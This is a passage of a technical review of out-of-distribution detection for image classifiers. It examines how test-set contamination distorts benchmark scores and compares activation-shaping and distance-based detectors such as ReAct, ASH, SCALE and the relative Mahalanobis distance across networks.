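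Feng and colleagues chose a threshold of −0.77 after repeated trials. Activations in such a network can be negative, and this cap sets every positive activation to −0.77. If the activations are centred near zero, the cap changes most of them, whereas Sun and colleagues designed ReAct to reduce a few unusually large ones. The result is evidence that an unusual cap can help detect closely related new classes on some networks, but it doesn't support the original explanation of why clipping works. The gain may also be overstated, because Feng and colleagues describe searching for the best parameters on the competition's dataset and don't mention a separate validation set.

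## How much of the difference comes from the test sets

The benchmark counts an error when a detector accepts an image from an OOD set, even if the image actually shows a training class and the detector is right. Changing the threshold can't fix the wrong label. If the hard sets contain more of these images than the easy ones, part of ReAct's apparent weakness on near-OOD images would come from wrong labels. Researchers also chose or grouped some of the hard sets by how badly existing classifiers or detectors did on them, so some of the difference between the hard and easy sets comes from how the sets were put together.

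### Training classes in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected about 400 random images from each of eleven test sets. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed any object from an ImageNet-1K class, and ignored unclear cases. The table gives their results for the sets relevant here and for NINCO, which they built to contain no contaminated images.

| Test set | ID contamination (%) |
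|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 |
| NINCO | 0 |

With samples of this size, the highest rates could be off by about five points either way. The inspection left out SUN, the remaining set in the standard benchmark. SUN shares most of its category names with Places, so it is probably heavily contaminated too.

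Contamination is categorical when a whole category of the OOD set overlaps with a training class. For example, Places has a hayfield category and ImageNet-1K has a hay class, while Textures has a honeycombed category and ImageNet-1K has a honeycomb class. Contamination is incidental when the category is new but a particular photograph includes an object from a training class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky, a zebra in a picture of a striped texture, or a plate next to a table knife.

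Filtering by category name removes categories that overlap with the training classes, but it misses training-class objects that appear in images from other categories. The ViM paper's version of Textures leaves out four overlapping categories, but 20.0% of its images still show a training class. Filtering by name can also miss an overlapping category. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither a broader nor a narrower term for any other dog class, yet the photographs filed under it mostly show German shepherds.

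The rates depend on a strict rule, under which a photograph of an empty desert road is ID if a pole stands beside the road, because ImageNet-1K has a class for poles. One could argue that a detector should flag this photograph anyway, since its main subject is unfamiliar. A looser rule would give lower rates of incidental contamination. This dispute doesn't affect NINCO, because its designers left out ambiguous images as well as contaminated ones.

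### A ceiling on AUROC

Suppose that a share q of an OOD set is contaminated, and that these images score like ordinary ID images. A perfect detector ranks every ID image above every truly OOD image, but it can do no better than chance when comparing ID images with contaminated ones. Its AUROC is therefore

AUROC = (1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2

At the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, the same detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images and none of the others, so its FPR95 is 0.95q. The table applies both formulas and compares the ceiling with ReAct's AUROC on a ResNet-50. The ceilings are new, unpublished calculations. ReAct's score for Places comes from Sun and colleagues, and the ranges span the results from the three ways Mondal and colleagues chose the threshold. All values are percentages.

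| Test set | Perfect detector, AUROC | Perfect detector, FPR95 | ReAct, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70.3 | 56.5 | 91.6 |
| SSB-hard | 79.2 | 39.5 | 72.5–73.2 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 24.3 | 89.7–92.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 97.6 | 4.7 | 89.9–91.9 |
| iNaturalist | 98.8 | 2.4 | 92.4–96.1 |
| NINCO | 100 | 0 | 80.5–81.9 |

On Places, ReAct scores 21 points above the supposed ceiling. This is possible only if the contaminated images, which show a training class, score lower than ordinary ID images. According to its published FPR95, ReAct accepted 33.85% of the Places images. Even if all of those were contaminated, they would make up only 57% of the contaminated images (33.85 / 59.5). ReAct must therefore have rejected at least 43% of the contaminated images, or about 38% if the true contamination rate is five points below 59.5%. These rejections count as correct on the benchmark, although the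 images show a training class.

ReAct therefore responds to something in Places besides the absence of known objects. One possible cause is composition, since a wide view of a landscape differs from the typical ImageNet photograph of a single object, and the energy score is sensitive to such covariate shift. Another possible cause is that the known objects are often small or partly hidden. The plain energy score also exceeded the ceiling, with an AUROC of 82.86%, so clipping is not the only cause.

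On SSB-hard, the ceiling makes ReAct look better. An AUROC of 73% is far from 100% but only about six points below 79.2%. If the contaminated images really did score like ID images, ReAct's AUROC on the rest of SSB-hard would be

(0.73 − 0.416 · 0.5) / 0.584 = 0.89

which is close to its score on far-OOD sets. Most of the difficulty of SSB-hard would then be an artefact, so it matters whether the assumption holds.

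### How contaminated images actually score

Bitterwolf and colleagues published the FPR95 of 26 networks before and after removing contaminated and unclear images from their samples, which makes it possible to calculate how many of the removed images each detector accepted. The percentages for Places fit a sample of 405 images, 153 of them clean. With BiT-s, a large ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1K, ReAct accepted 227 of the 405 images and 60 of the 153 clean ones, so it accepted 167 of the 252 removed images, or 66%.

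The SSB-hard rates printed for the full sample almost certainly describe only the removed images. They fit a sample of 192 images, while the rates for the clean sample fit 208, and the two add up to 400. The table therefore lists the "full" rates as rates for the removed images. It shows the percentage of images that ReAct accepted at the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images.

| Network | Places, removed | Places, clean | SSB-hard, removed | SSB-hard, clean |
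|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-s | 66 | 39 | 87 | 89 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 82 | 50 | 86 | 82 |
| SwinV2-B | 78 | 49 | 83 | 81 |
| XCiT-M | 77 | 60 | 85 | 82 |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 72 | 35 | 72 | 45 |
| ViT-B-224, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 69 | 27 | 76 | 55 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |

If contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, ReAct would accept about 95% of the removed images. It accepts far fewer with every network except the ResNet-50, where it accepts almost everything. Some of the removed images are unclear, but they cannot explain the whole shortfall. With BiT-s on Places, ReAct accepted at most 74% of the images that definitely show a training class, even if it rejected all 27 unclear ones. The ceiling is therefore not a strict limit, especially on Places.

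With BiT-s, the plain energy score accepted 84% of the removed Places images and 61% of the clean ones, while ReAct accepted 66% and 39%. Clipping made the detector reject many more scenes, almost regardless of whether they showed a training class. MSP accepted 87% of the removed images in both Places and SSB-hard, while ReAct accepted far fewer in Places than in SSB-hard. This fits the idea that clipping penalises scene-like composition. But BiT-s may be a special case, because with the other networks in the table, the gap between the two sets is no wider for ReAct than for MSP.

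The SSB-hard columns cast doubt on the estimate of 89%. For ReAct to do that well on the clean images, it would have to reject them much more often than the contaminated ones. With the first four networks in the table, all trained only on ImageNet-1K, it accepted both groups at nearly the same rate, so cleaning SSB-hard would hardly change its results. The ResNet-50 that Mondal and colleagues used was also trained only on ImageNet-1K, so ReAct's AUROC with that network on the clean SSB-hard images is probably closer to 73% than to 89%.

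Contamination matters more for the two pretrained networks, where ReAct's acceptance rate was 27 and 21 percentage points lower on the clean images than on the removed ones. Accepting an image because it contains a known object counts as an error on a contaminated test set, so networks that recognise known objects well are penalised more. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that MSP rejected the image, which counted as correct.

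### Groups based on difficulty

Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty, so a low average on the near-OOD group is expected and confirms little by itself. A test set can be difficult because its images resemble the training classes, but also because it is contaminated with images that belong to those classes. A heavily contaminated set could therefore end up in the near-OOD group even if its clean images were easy to detect.

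The far-OOD group may have the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues note that iNaturalist and Textures became popular tests for ImageNet classifiers after Huang and Li used them. Researchers who developed detectors on these sets had reason to keep only the ideas that worked there. Sun and colleagues, for instance, observed the skew in activations on the same sets they used to evaluate ReAct. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from which sets the designers used during development.

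The CIFAR benchmarks offer a partial check, because Zhang and colleagues grouped those test sets by content. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because these overlapped with CIFAR classes. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP did slightly better on the near-OOD group than on the far-OOD group, so the images were not grouped by difficulty. ReAct's AUROC was 2.6 points above MSP's on far-OOD images and 0.5 points above it on near-OOD images. ReAct's advantage also shrinks on ImageNet-1K, from 8.4 points to 1.4. The drop on CIFAR-100 is much smaller, though, and only weakly supports the ImageNet-1K result.

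### Images chosen to fool a ResNet-50

ImageNet-O has a stronger selection effect. It contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. Its designers selected images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes classified with high confidence. MSP uses the top probability as its score, so they chose images on which MSP fails with that kind of network.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ReAct on a sample of ImageNet-O. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for the 309 images that remained after cleaning.

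| Network | MSP | Energy score | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| BiT-s | 96.8 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.3 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 82.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.1 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 59.9 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 58.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

MSP is no better than guessing on the ResNet-50 and BiT-s, both of which resemble the network that selected the images. Contamination does not explain this, because ReAct's FPR95 was almost the same before cleaning (92.0% on the ResNet-50 and 90.8% on BiT-s) as afterwards.

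The difficulty of ImageNet-O depends on the network under test. With the ResNet-50, MSP had a much higher FPR95 on cleaned ImageNet-O than on NINCO (95.5% against 72.4%). Liang and colleagues, who describe ImageNet-O's categories as disjoint from ImageNet's, found the reverse with a CLIP network they had not trained further. Its highest softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 75.9% on ImageNet-O and 79.7% on NINCO.

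The selection also distorts comparisons between detectors. Because the images were picked for their high top probability, a score that uses other information has an advantage over MSP. On the ResNet-50, ReAct beats MSP by three percentage points on ImageNet-O but loses by 25 on NINCO. ReAct has a lower FPR95 than MSP with at least 20 of the 26 networks on cleaned ImageNet-O, compared with 14 on NINCO. A good result for ReAct on ImageNet-O is therefore weak evidence that it improves on MSP for near-OOD images in general.

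### Easy and hard sets after cleaning

The two halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark avoid this problem because its designers separated them by distance in WordNet, without using a detector. Both halves come from ImageNet-21K, so their photographs look similar. If contamination were the main source of difficulty, SSB-easy should be harder than SSB-hard, because it is more contaminated (53.4% against 41.6%).

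The next table compares them with iNaturalist, using only the clean images that Bitterwolf and colleagues kept. Each cell gives the FPR95 in percent for MSP and then for ReAct.

| Network | iNaturalist | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | 45.7, 26.9 | 55.6, 55.0 | 78.4, 77.9 |
| BiT-s | 59.8, 48.6 | 60.3, 70.9 | 88.9, 88.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 46.7, 43.9 | 57.0, 53.6 | 77.4, 81.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 44.4, 42.8 | 53.6, 50.3 | 71.2, 82.2 |
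| EfficientNet-B7 | 43.1, 56.1 | 57.6, 58.3 | 73.1, 78.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 13.6, 5.7 | 39.1, 29.8 | 55.8, 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.9, 99.7 | 60.9, 92.7 | 81.2, 98.6 |

Both detectors accept more images from SSB-hard than from SSB-easy with every network, so closeness to the training classes makes detection harder even without contamination. With the first four networks, ReAct beats MSP on iNaturalist by 2 to 19 percentage points, but on SSB-hard it roughly ties with MSP or does worse.

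The pretrained ConvNeXt-T is an exception, since ReAct's lead over MSP grows from 8 points on iNaturalist to 11 on SSB-hard. The SSB classes come from ImageNet-21K, so the network's pretraining data probably included labelled images of many of them. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how ReAct performs on classes absent from a network's training data.

A comparison of iNaturalist with NINCO supports the same conclusion for the kind of network on which ReAct was designed. Both sets are almost free of contamination, yet on the ResNet-50 that Mondal and colleagues tested, ReAct's AUROC is more than ten points lower on NINCO. Wrong labels in 2.5% of the iNaturalist images cannot produce such a gap. Selection could account for some of it, because Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging classes when they built NINCO. But they chose those classes by judgement and by content, and the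 images are difficult because they show new things that look like familiar ones, which is the kind of difficulty that matters here.

On the more accurate ResNet-50 that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, ReAct accepted 99.7% of the clean iNaturalist images as in-distribution, while MSP accepted 49.9%. These are clean photographs of plants, and MSP handles them much better, so neither contamination nor resemblance to the training classes can explain ReAct's failure.

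## Whether later activation-shaping methods repair the failure

On the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested for OpenOOD v1.5, ASH's AUROC was 0.8 points higher than ReAct's on near-OOD images (78.17% vs. 77.38%), where ReAct struggles, and 2.1 points higher on far-OOD images (95.74% vs. 93.67%), where ReAct already did well. Later methods raised the near-OOD score further on this network, but some of them fail badly on networks where ReAct still works.

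### Removing low activations

ReAct changes only the activations above its cap. VRA also sets the lowest activations to zero:

h̃ᵢ = 0 if hᵢ < α

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ if α ≤ hᵢ ≤ β

h̃ᵢ = β if hᵢ > β

The developer sets both thresholds, α and β, as percentiles of the activations on ID images.

Test results conflict on whether VRA detects near-OOD images better than ReAct. Mondal and colleagues found that VRA beat ReAct on a ResNet-50 by 0.5 points on near-OOD images and 0.7 on far-OOD images. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) also compared the two on a ResNet-50, but reported that VRA scored 1.7 points higher than ReAct on far-OOD images and 0.6 lower on near-OOD images. VRA gained most on Textures (3.4 points) and lost 1.8 points on SSB-hard. Guglielmo and Masana, by contrast, improved detection on ImageNet-1K by raising low activations.

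ASH removes far more than VRA. It keeps only the largest activations in each image and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the image. In the variant called ASH-S, the factor is exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above t)

and t is the p-th percentile of that image's own activations. ASH-S then computes

h̃ᵢ = 0 if hᵢ ≤ t

h̃ᵢ = exp(r) · hᵢ if hᵢ > t

With p = 85, the method keeps about 307 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations. It gives a smaller boost to images whose activation is concentrated in a few units, rather than capping large activations. The boost is smaller because r, the ratio of total activation to the activation kept, is close to 1 for these images.

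### Scaling without removing anything

Xu and colleagues argued that ASH works because of the scaling and in spite of the pruning. Their method, SCALE, uses the same factor but applies it to every activation:

h̃ᵢ = exp(r) · hᵢ

To illustrate the difference, suppose a network has four activations and one class, whose logit is their sum, and t lies between the second- and third-largest activations.

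| | Familiar image | Near-OOD image | Far-OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.96, 0.80, 0.64, 0.48 | 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Score without shaping | 3.60 | 2.88 | 3.60 |
| r | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Factor exp(r) | 5.14 | 5.14 | 2.98 |
| Score with ASH-S | 11.3 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Score with SCALE | 18.5 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

Without shaping, the far-OOD image scores the same as the familiar one because of a single activation of 3.0. Both methods separate the two images, but SCALE separates them more clearly. Pruning removes 39% of the familiar image's total activation and only 8% of the far-OOD image's, which counteracts the scaling.

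The near-OOD image is a copy of the familiar one at 80% strength. Both get the same factor because r depends on how the activation is spread over the units, not on its total. SCALE therefore keeps the near-OOD image's score 20% below the familiar image's, a difference that a low enough ReAct cap would erase. But SCALE doesn't widen the difference in relative terms. If all images had equally spread activations, SCALE would leave their ranking unchanged.

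On a ResNet-50, SCALE raised the energy score's near-OOD AUROC from 75.89% to 81.36%, so near-OOD images must differ from ID images in the spread of their activations, at least on this network. Kim and colleagues proved that scaling also makes the energy score behave more like the maximum logit, because it widens the gaps between logits. This effect explains little of the gain, since the maximum logit alone reaches only 76.46%.

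Xu and colleagues tested scaling and pruning separately to support their argument about pruning. As p rose to 85, AUROC improved with scaling alone and worsened with pruning alone. SCALE beat ASH-S by 1.73 points on near-OOD images but by only 0.06 on far-OOD images. Xu and colleagues' theory assumes that ID activations have a higher ratio of centre to spread than OOD activations, but Guglielmo and Masana found this in only one of the four cases they checked.

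SCALE also avoids ReAct's small loss of accuracy. It multiplies all activations by one positive number, which preserves the order of the logits except for the effect of the final layer's bias terms. Accuracy stayed at 76.18% with SCALE, compared with 75.58% for ReAct and 75.51% for ASH-S.

Xu and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 for another ten epochs, giving more weight to images with a high value of the same factor. This raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC to 84.01%. With ten more epochs of ordinary training instead, the AUROC rose about half as much, to 82.67%. Both approaches require further training, which ReAct was meant to avoid.

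### Deriving the shape of the function

The designers of ReAct and ASH proposed simple rules. VRA's designers used optimisation, looking for a function that separates the average ID and OOD activations while staying close to the original values. Mondal and colleagues also use optimisation, but they compare whole distributions instead of averages. They search for the function that minimises

Loss = −D + α · [ I(Z; Z̃) − β · I(Z̃; Y) ]

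Z is an activation before reshaping, Z̃ is the activation after reshaping, and Y indicates whether the image is ID or OOD. D measures how far apart the reshaped ID and OOD activations are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The bracketed term favors functions that discard detail about the activation but keep what distinguishes ID from OOD.

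The best function depends on the assumed OOD distribution. When it has heavier tails than a bell curve, the result sets small activations to zero, as VRA and ASH do. Nobody knows the OOD distribution in advance, so Mondal and colleagues propose a flexible function, PLF, made of three straight lines:

f(h) = a + (b − a) · h / t₁ for 0 ≤ h < t₁

f(h) = b + d + m₁ · (h − t₁) for t₁ ≤ h < t₂

f(h) = b + d + m₁ · (t₂ − t₁) + m₂ · (h − t₂) for h ≥ t₂

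ReAct is the special case of PLF with a = 0, b = t₁, d = 0, m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0 and t₂ = c. VRA is the case with a = b = 0, d = t₁, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0. PLF can therefore reproduce either method or shape activations differently, but a developer has to tune seven numbers instead of ReAct's one.

On the ResNet-50, PLF reached 78.15% on near-OOD images and 96.24% on far-OOD images, which are 0.8 and 2.6 points above ReAct. With a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200, its near-OOD AUROC was 83.28%, which is 1.4 points above ReAct but no better than MSP's 83.34%. On CIFAR-10, PLF scored higher than MSP, with 89.47% compared with 88.03%.

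The far-OOD gain may come partly from tuning, because the tuning images share a source with one far-OOD test set. The results also suggest a limit to how much reshaping each activation separately can help. A function with seven free settings, which includes clipping as a special case, gained less than a point over clipping on near-OOD images.

### Using what the classifier ignores

A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, so activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) argue that these directions interfere with methods such as ReAct. For example, with a single class whose weights are (1, 1), the activations (1, 1) and (1.8, 0.2) both give a logit of 2, but clipping activations at 1 leaves the first logit at 2 and lowers the second to 1.2.

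Their method, ActSub, splits each activation vector into two parts. It applies singular value decomposition to the final layer's weights, which ranks directions by how strongly they affect the logits. The decisive part contains the directions with the strongest effect, and the insignificant part contains the rest. ActSub divides them so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images. It then proceeds in three steps:

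1. Apply ReAct, ASH or SCALE to the decisive part and compute the energy score.
2. Compare the insignificant part with those of the most similar training images, using the average cosine similarity s, and compute −log(1 − s).
3. Raise the second score to a power λ and multiply it by the first.

In the example above, the decisive part of both vectors is (1, 1), so clipping treats them alike.

Removing the interference improved clipping only slightly on near-OOD images. ActSub raised ReAct's AUROC on the ResNet-50 by 2.9 points on far-OOD images but by only 0.3 on near-OOD images. With SCALE, the larger gain was on near-OOD images, where ActSub raised AUROC by 2.9 points to 84.24%. On far-OOD images it raised AUROC by 0.4 points to 96.96%.

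With SCALE, the decisive part alone scored 84.90% on near-OOD images, while the insignificant part alone scored 67.51%. The gap was much smaller on far-OOD images, where they scored 93.58% and 92.74%. Zöngür and colleagues tuned the decisive part with ImageNet-R counted as ID, which favours settings that tolerate a change of style. The other methods were not tuned this way, so tuning may explain some of ActSub's lead.

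Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, make a related split for each image's predicted class. If w is that class's weight vector, they divide the activations into a part that points along w and a residual at right angles to it:

h = (h · w / ‖w‖²) · w + residual

The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit. CORE uses cosine similarity to compare the residual's direction with the average residual direction of training images from that class. It then puts this similarity and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. About 13 training images per class are enough to estimate the average direction.

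CORE could in principle detect a fur seal that the network labels "sea lion" if the seal's coat shifts the network's activations in a direction that does not affect the "sea lion" logit.

The results are mixed. On a Swin-B trained for ImageNet-1K, CORE raised the energy score's average AUROC by 5.2 points on the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO (from 81.8% to 87.0%) and by 6.3 points on OpenOOD's three far-OOD sets (from 89.2% to 95.5%). But with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CORE gained 2.7 points on far-OOD images and lost 1.4 on near-OOD images. The CORE paper acknowledges that the residual becomes less informative when new classes are extremely close to the training classes.

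It also argues that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal directions. That doesn't follow, since signals from orthogonal directions can still vary together across images. The measured correlations, 0.30 and 0.40 in two settings, are weak but not zero.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD gains on one ResNet-50

The table compares these methods on the OpenOOD sets with a ResNet-50. The last two columns show how much of the gap between ReAct's score and 100% each method closed. Kim and colleagues designed anti-coherence scaling for other kinds of network. Its near-OOD and far-OOD scores are averages of their results on the individual sets.

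| Method | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD shortfall removed | Far-OOD shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | | |
| ActSub with ReAct | 77.70 | 96.56 | 1% | 46% |
| VRA | 77.91 | 94.36 | 2% | 11% |
| PLF | 78.15 | 96.24 | 3% | 41% |
| ASH, in OpenOOD | 78.17 | 95.74 | 3% | 33% |
| ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 | 10% | 44% |
| SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 | 18% | 45% |
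| Anti-coherence scaling | 82.04 | 96.38 | 21% | 43% |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.24 | 96.96 | 30% | 52% |

The two ASH scores probably come from different variants. CORE is missing because its paper gives only an average over eight datasets for this network. CORE and SCALE tied on that average at 86.7%.

SCALE and the methods built on it improved on ReAct by more points on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. By that measure, they repaired part of the failure on this network. But far-OOD scores had little room left to rise, and every method in the table closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images. ActSub with SCALE still leaves a gap more than five times as large on near-OOD images as on far-OOD images.

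AUROC also makes the near-OOD results look better than they would be in practice. At the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, Kim and colleagues found that SCALE accepted 78% of SSB-hard images and 62% of NINCO images as in-distribution, while MSP accepted 84% and 76%. SCALE accepted only 11% of the iNaturalist plants.

The newer shaping functions also still react to an image's appearance. Mondal and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 to separate ordinary photographs from the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. PLF scored 84.70%, ASH 83.91% and ReAct 82.33%, each higher than the same method's near-OOD score. Mondal and colleagues count flagging a corrupted image as a success because corruption can also mislead a classifier, but it is an error for a detector meant to find new classes, since the image still shows a training class.

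Another approach keeps clipping and combines it with a second method. In their 2024 SSB challenge entry, Feng and colleagues combined ReAct with test-time augmentation, which runs the network on several altered copies of an image and pools the results. Their gain from ReAct depended on an unusual cap, so it is weak evidence that the combination would help other networks.

### Networks with negative activations

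ASH and SCALE fail on many networks whose activations can be negative. The CORE paper reports that ASH's average AUROC fell to 36.8% on a vision transformer and 53.4% on Swin-B, while ReAct scored 81.8% and 86.7% on the same two networks. At 36.8%, ASH usually ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one, which is well below the 50% expected by chance, although the paper describes this result as near chance. Mondal and colleagues found even lower scores on a ViT-B/16, 18.5% for ASH-S and 35.7% for VRA.

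Removing low values does more damage on these networks because ASH and VRA also set strongly negative activations to zero, and those activations can be good evidence for a class.

SCALE keeps these values, but its scaling factor becomes unreliable. Layer normalisation centres the activations, so before any learned adjustment they sum to zero for every image, which makes r = 0, and SCALE multiplies them by 1. After the adjustment, r depends on how nearly the positive and negative values cancel. For example, if only the two largest activations are above t, (3, 1, −1, −2) gives r = 1/4 = 0.25 and (3, 1, −1, −2.9) gives r = 0.1/4 = 0.025.

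Kim and colleagues fix this by using absolute values, so r becomes the sum of all |hᵢ| divided by the sum of the largest ones. The two vectors then have almost the same r, 1.40 and 1.34. In networks without negative activations, r stays the same. On SwinV2-B, using absolute values raised SCALE's average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets from 51.2% to 81.1%.

They then lower the factor for images in which many activations count against the predicted class. Let P be the sum of the positive terms in that class's logit, and N the sum of the negative terms without their minus signs. The anti-coherence A and the new factor are

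A = N / (P + N)

Factor = exp(r − λA)

An activation of 3 with weight 1 and an activation of 1 with weight −1 give P = 3, N = 1 and A = 0.25. OOD images tended to have a higher A on every network Kim and colleagues examined. Adding this term raised the SwinV2-B average to 85.1%, but the ResNet-50 average rose by only 0.4 points.

Kim and colleagues tested ten networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. Each cell in the table gives two average AUROCs in percent, first for near-OOD images and then for far-OOD images, calculated from their results for each image set.

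| Network | MSP | ReAct | SCALE | Anti-coherence scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1, 84.6 | 77.4, 93.3 | 81.3, 96.2 | 82.0, 96.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.6, 84.2 | 78.8, 93.5 | 81.6, 96.2 | 81.9, 96.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 73.6, 82.6 | 71.9, 91.0 | 75.0, 94.4 | 75.9, 94.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.2, 81.7 | 77.6, 81.8 | 64.6, 64.2 | 79.2, 91.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.6, 85.3 | 69.3, 85.0 | 59.1, 74.5 | 73.0, 89.5 |
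| SwinV2-B | 77.1, 84.8 | 77.8, 89.6 | 46.9, 54.2 | 76.3, 90.9 |
| Swin-B | 74.9, 82.3 | 74.4, 86.2 | 59.2, 66.5 | 74.0, 89.5 |
| BEiTv2-B | 77.6, 87.9 | 76.2, 90.8 | 61.8, 70.2 | 76.6, 92.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 76.9, 87.1 | 69.3, 78.3 | 72.0, 86.2 | 75.8, 88.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 74.7, 82.7 | 67.7, 84.4 | 46.0, 54.0 | 70.7, 90.4 |
| Average | 75.9, 84.3 | 74.1, 87.4 | 64.7, 75.7 | 76.5, 92.0 |

SCALE does better than ReAct on the first three networks, which have only non-negative activations, but much worse on most of the others. Its near-OOD average over all ten networks is nine points below ReAct's. SCALE therefore improves results on the ResNet-50, but its performance depends more on the network than ReAct's does.

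Anti-coherence scaling solves that problem for far-OOD images, where it beats MSP on all ten networks, by 7.7 points on average. On near-OOD images its average lead is only 0.6 points, and it falls below MSP on six networks. No other activation-shaping method in the comparison does much better on near-OOD images. AdaSCALE-A, which uses gradients to choose a separate percentile for each image, has the highest near-OOD average, at 76.8%.

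The near-OOD average combines two sets with different results. Anti-coherence scaling beats MSP on NINCO with eight networks, but on SSB-hard only with the two ResNets and MobileNet-v2. Kim and colleagues list SSB-hard as a weakness. The fur seal example suggests why. If a seal activates the same units as a sea lion, few of its activations count against "sea lion", so its anti-coherence is as low as a familiar image's.

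Two models with the same architecture can also give different results. The CORE paper used a Swin-B with different weights, and the plain energy score had an AUROC of 84.4% on NINCO, compared with 64.3% in the tests by Kim and colleagues. A good score on Swin-B in one paper may therefore not carry over to a Swin-B with other weights.

ASH can also fail when there are no negative activations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD, it lowered the energy score's AUROC from 87.6% to 75.3% on near-OOD images and from 91.2% to 78.5% on far-OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana found that OOD images have weaker top activations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which may explain the failure. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that ASH-S raised the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 94.6% to 96.6%, and SCALE raised it to 97.3%. On one of the OpenOOD ResNet-18 networks,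 anti-coherence scaling beat MSP by about two points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

### Distances from the training classes

Some detectors don't look for large activations at all. They measure how far an image's activation vector lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance from an activation vector h to the mean μₖ of class k takes account of how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

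Dₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within classes. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection:

Relative distance = minₖ Dₖ − D₀

D₀ is the distance to the mean of all the training images, using the covariance of the whole training set. Subtracting it removes variation that isn't specific to any class. A lower relative distance means a more familiar image. A large activation counts against the image only if it is unusual for the nearest class, and an unusually small activation also counts against it.

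The table compares this detector with others on two networks trained for ImageNet-1K. The figures for MSP and anti-coherence scaling come from Kim and colleagues, and the rest come from Zöngür and colleagues. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for near-OOD images and then for far-OOD images.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
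|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.1, 84.6 | 73.6, 85.3 |
| SCALE | 81.4, 96.5 | 59.0, 75.2 |
| Anti-coherence scaling | 82.0, 96.4 | 73.0, 89.5 |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.2, 97.0 | 77.1, 90.6 |
| ActSub with GEN | 77.8, 95.9 | 78.5, 91.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0, 86.4 | 80.1, 92.6 |

On the ViT-B/16, the relative Mahalanobis distance scores best on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and its lead over MSP is similar on the two (6.5 and 7.3 points). On the ResNet-50, it is only slightly better than MSP. ActSub with SCALE comes closest to working on both networks, but part of its score also comes from comparing images with the training set. Zöngür and colleagues used a different λ for each network.

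Results for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance depend even more on the network. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, its average AUROC over the five sets ranged from 51.6% on MobileNet-v2 to 88.7% on BEiTv2-B. It beat anti-coherence scaling on all seven networks that can have negative activations and lost on the other three. CADRef, which compares an image's activations with the averages for its predicted class, varied less, scoring at least 86% on nine of the ten networks and 79.4% on EfficientNet-B1. These averages combine near-OOD and far-OOD sets, so they may hide the weakness on near-OOD images that affects activation shaping.

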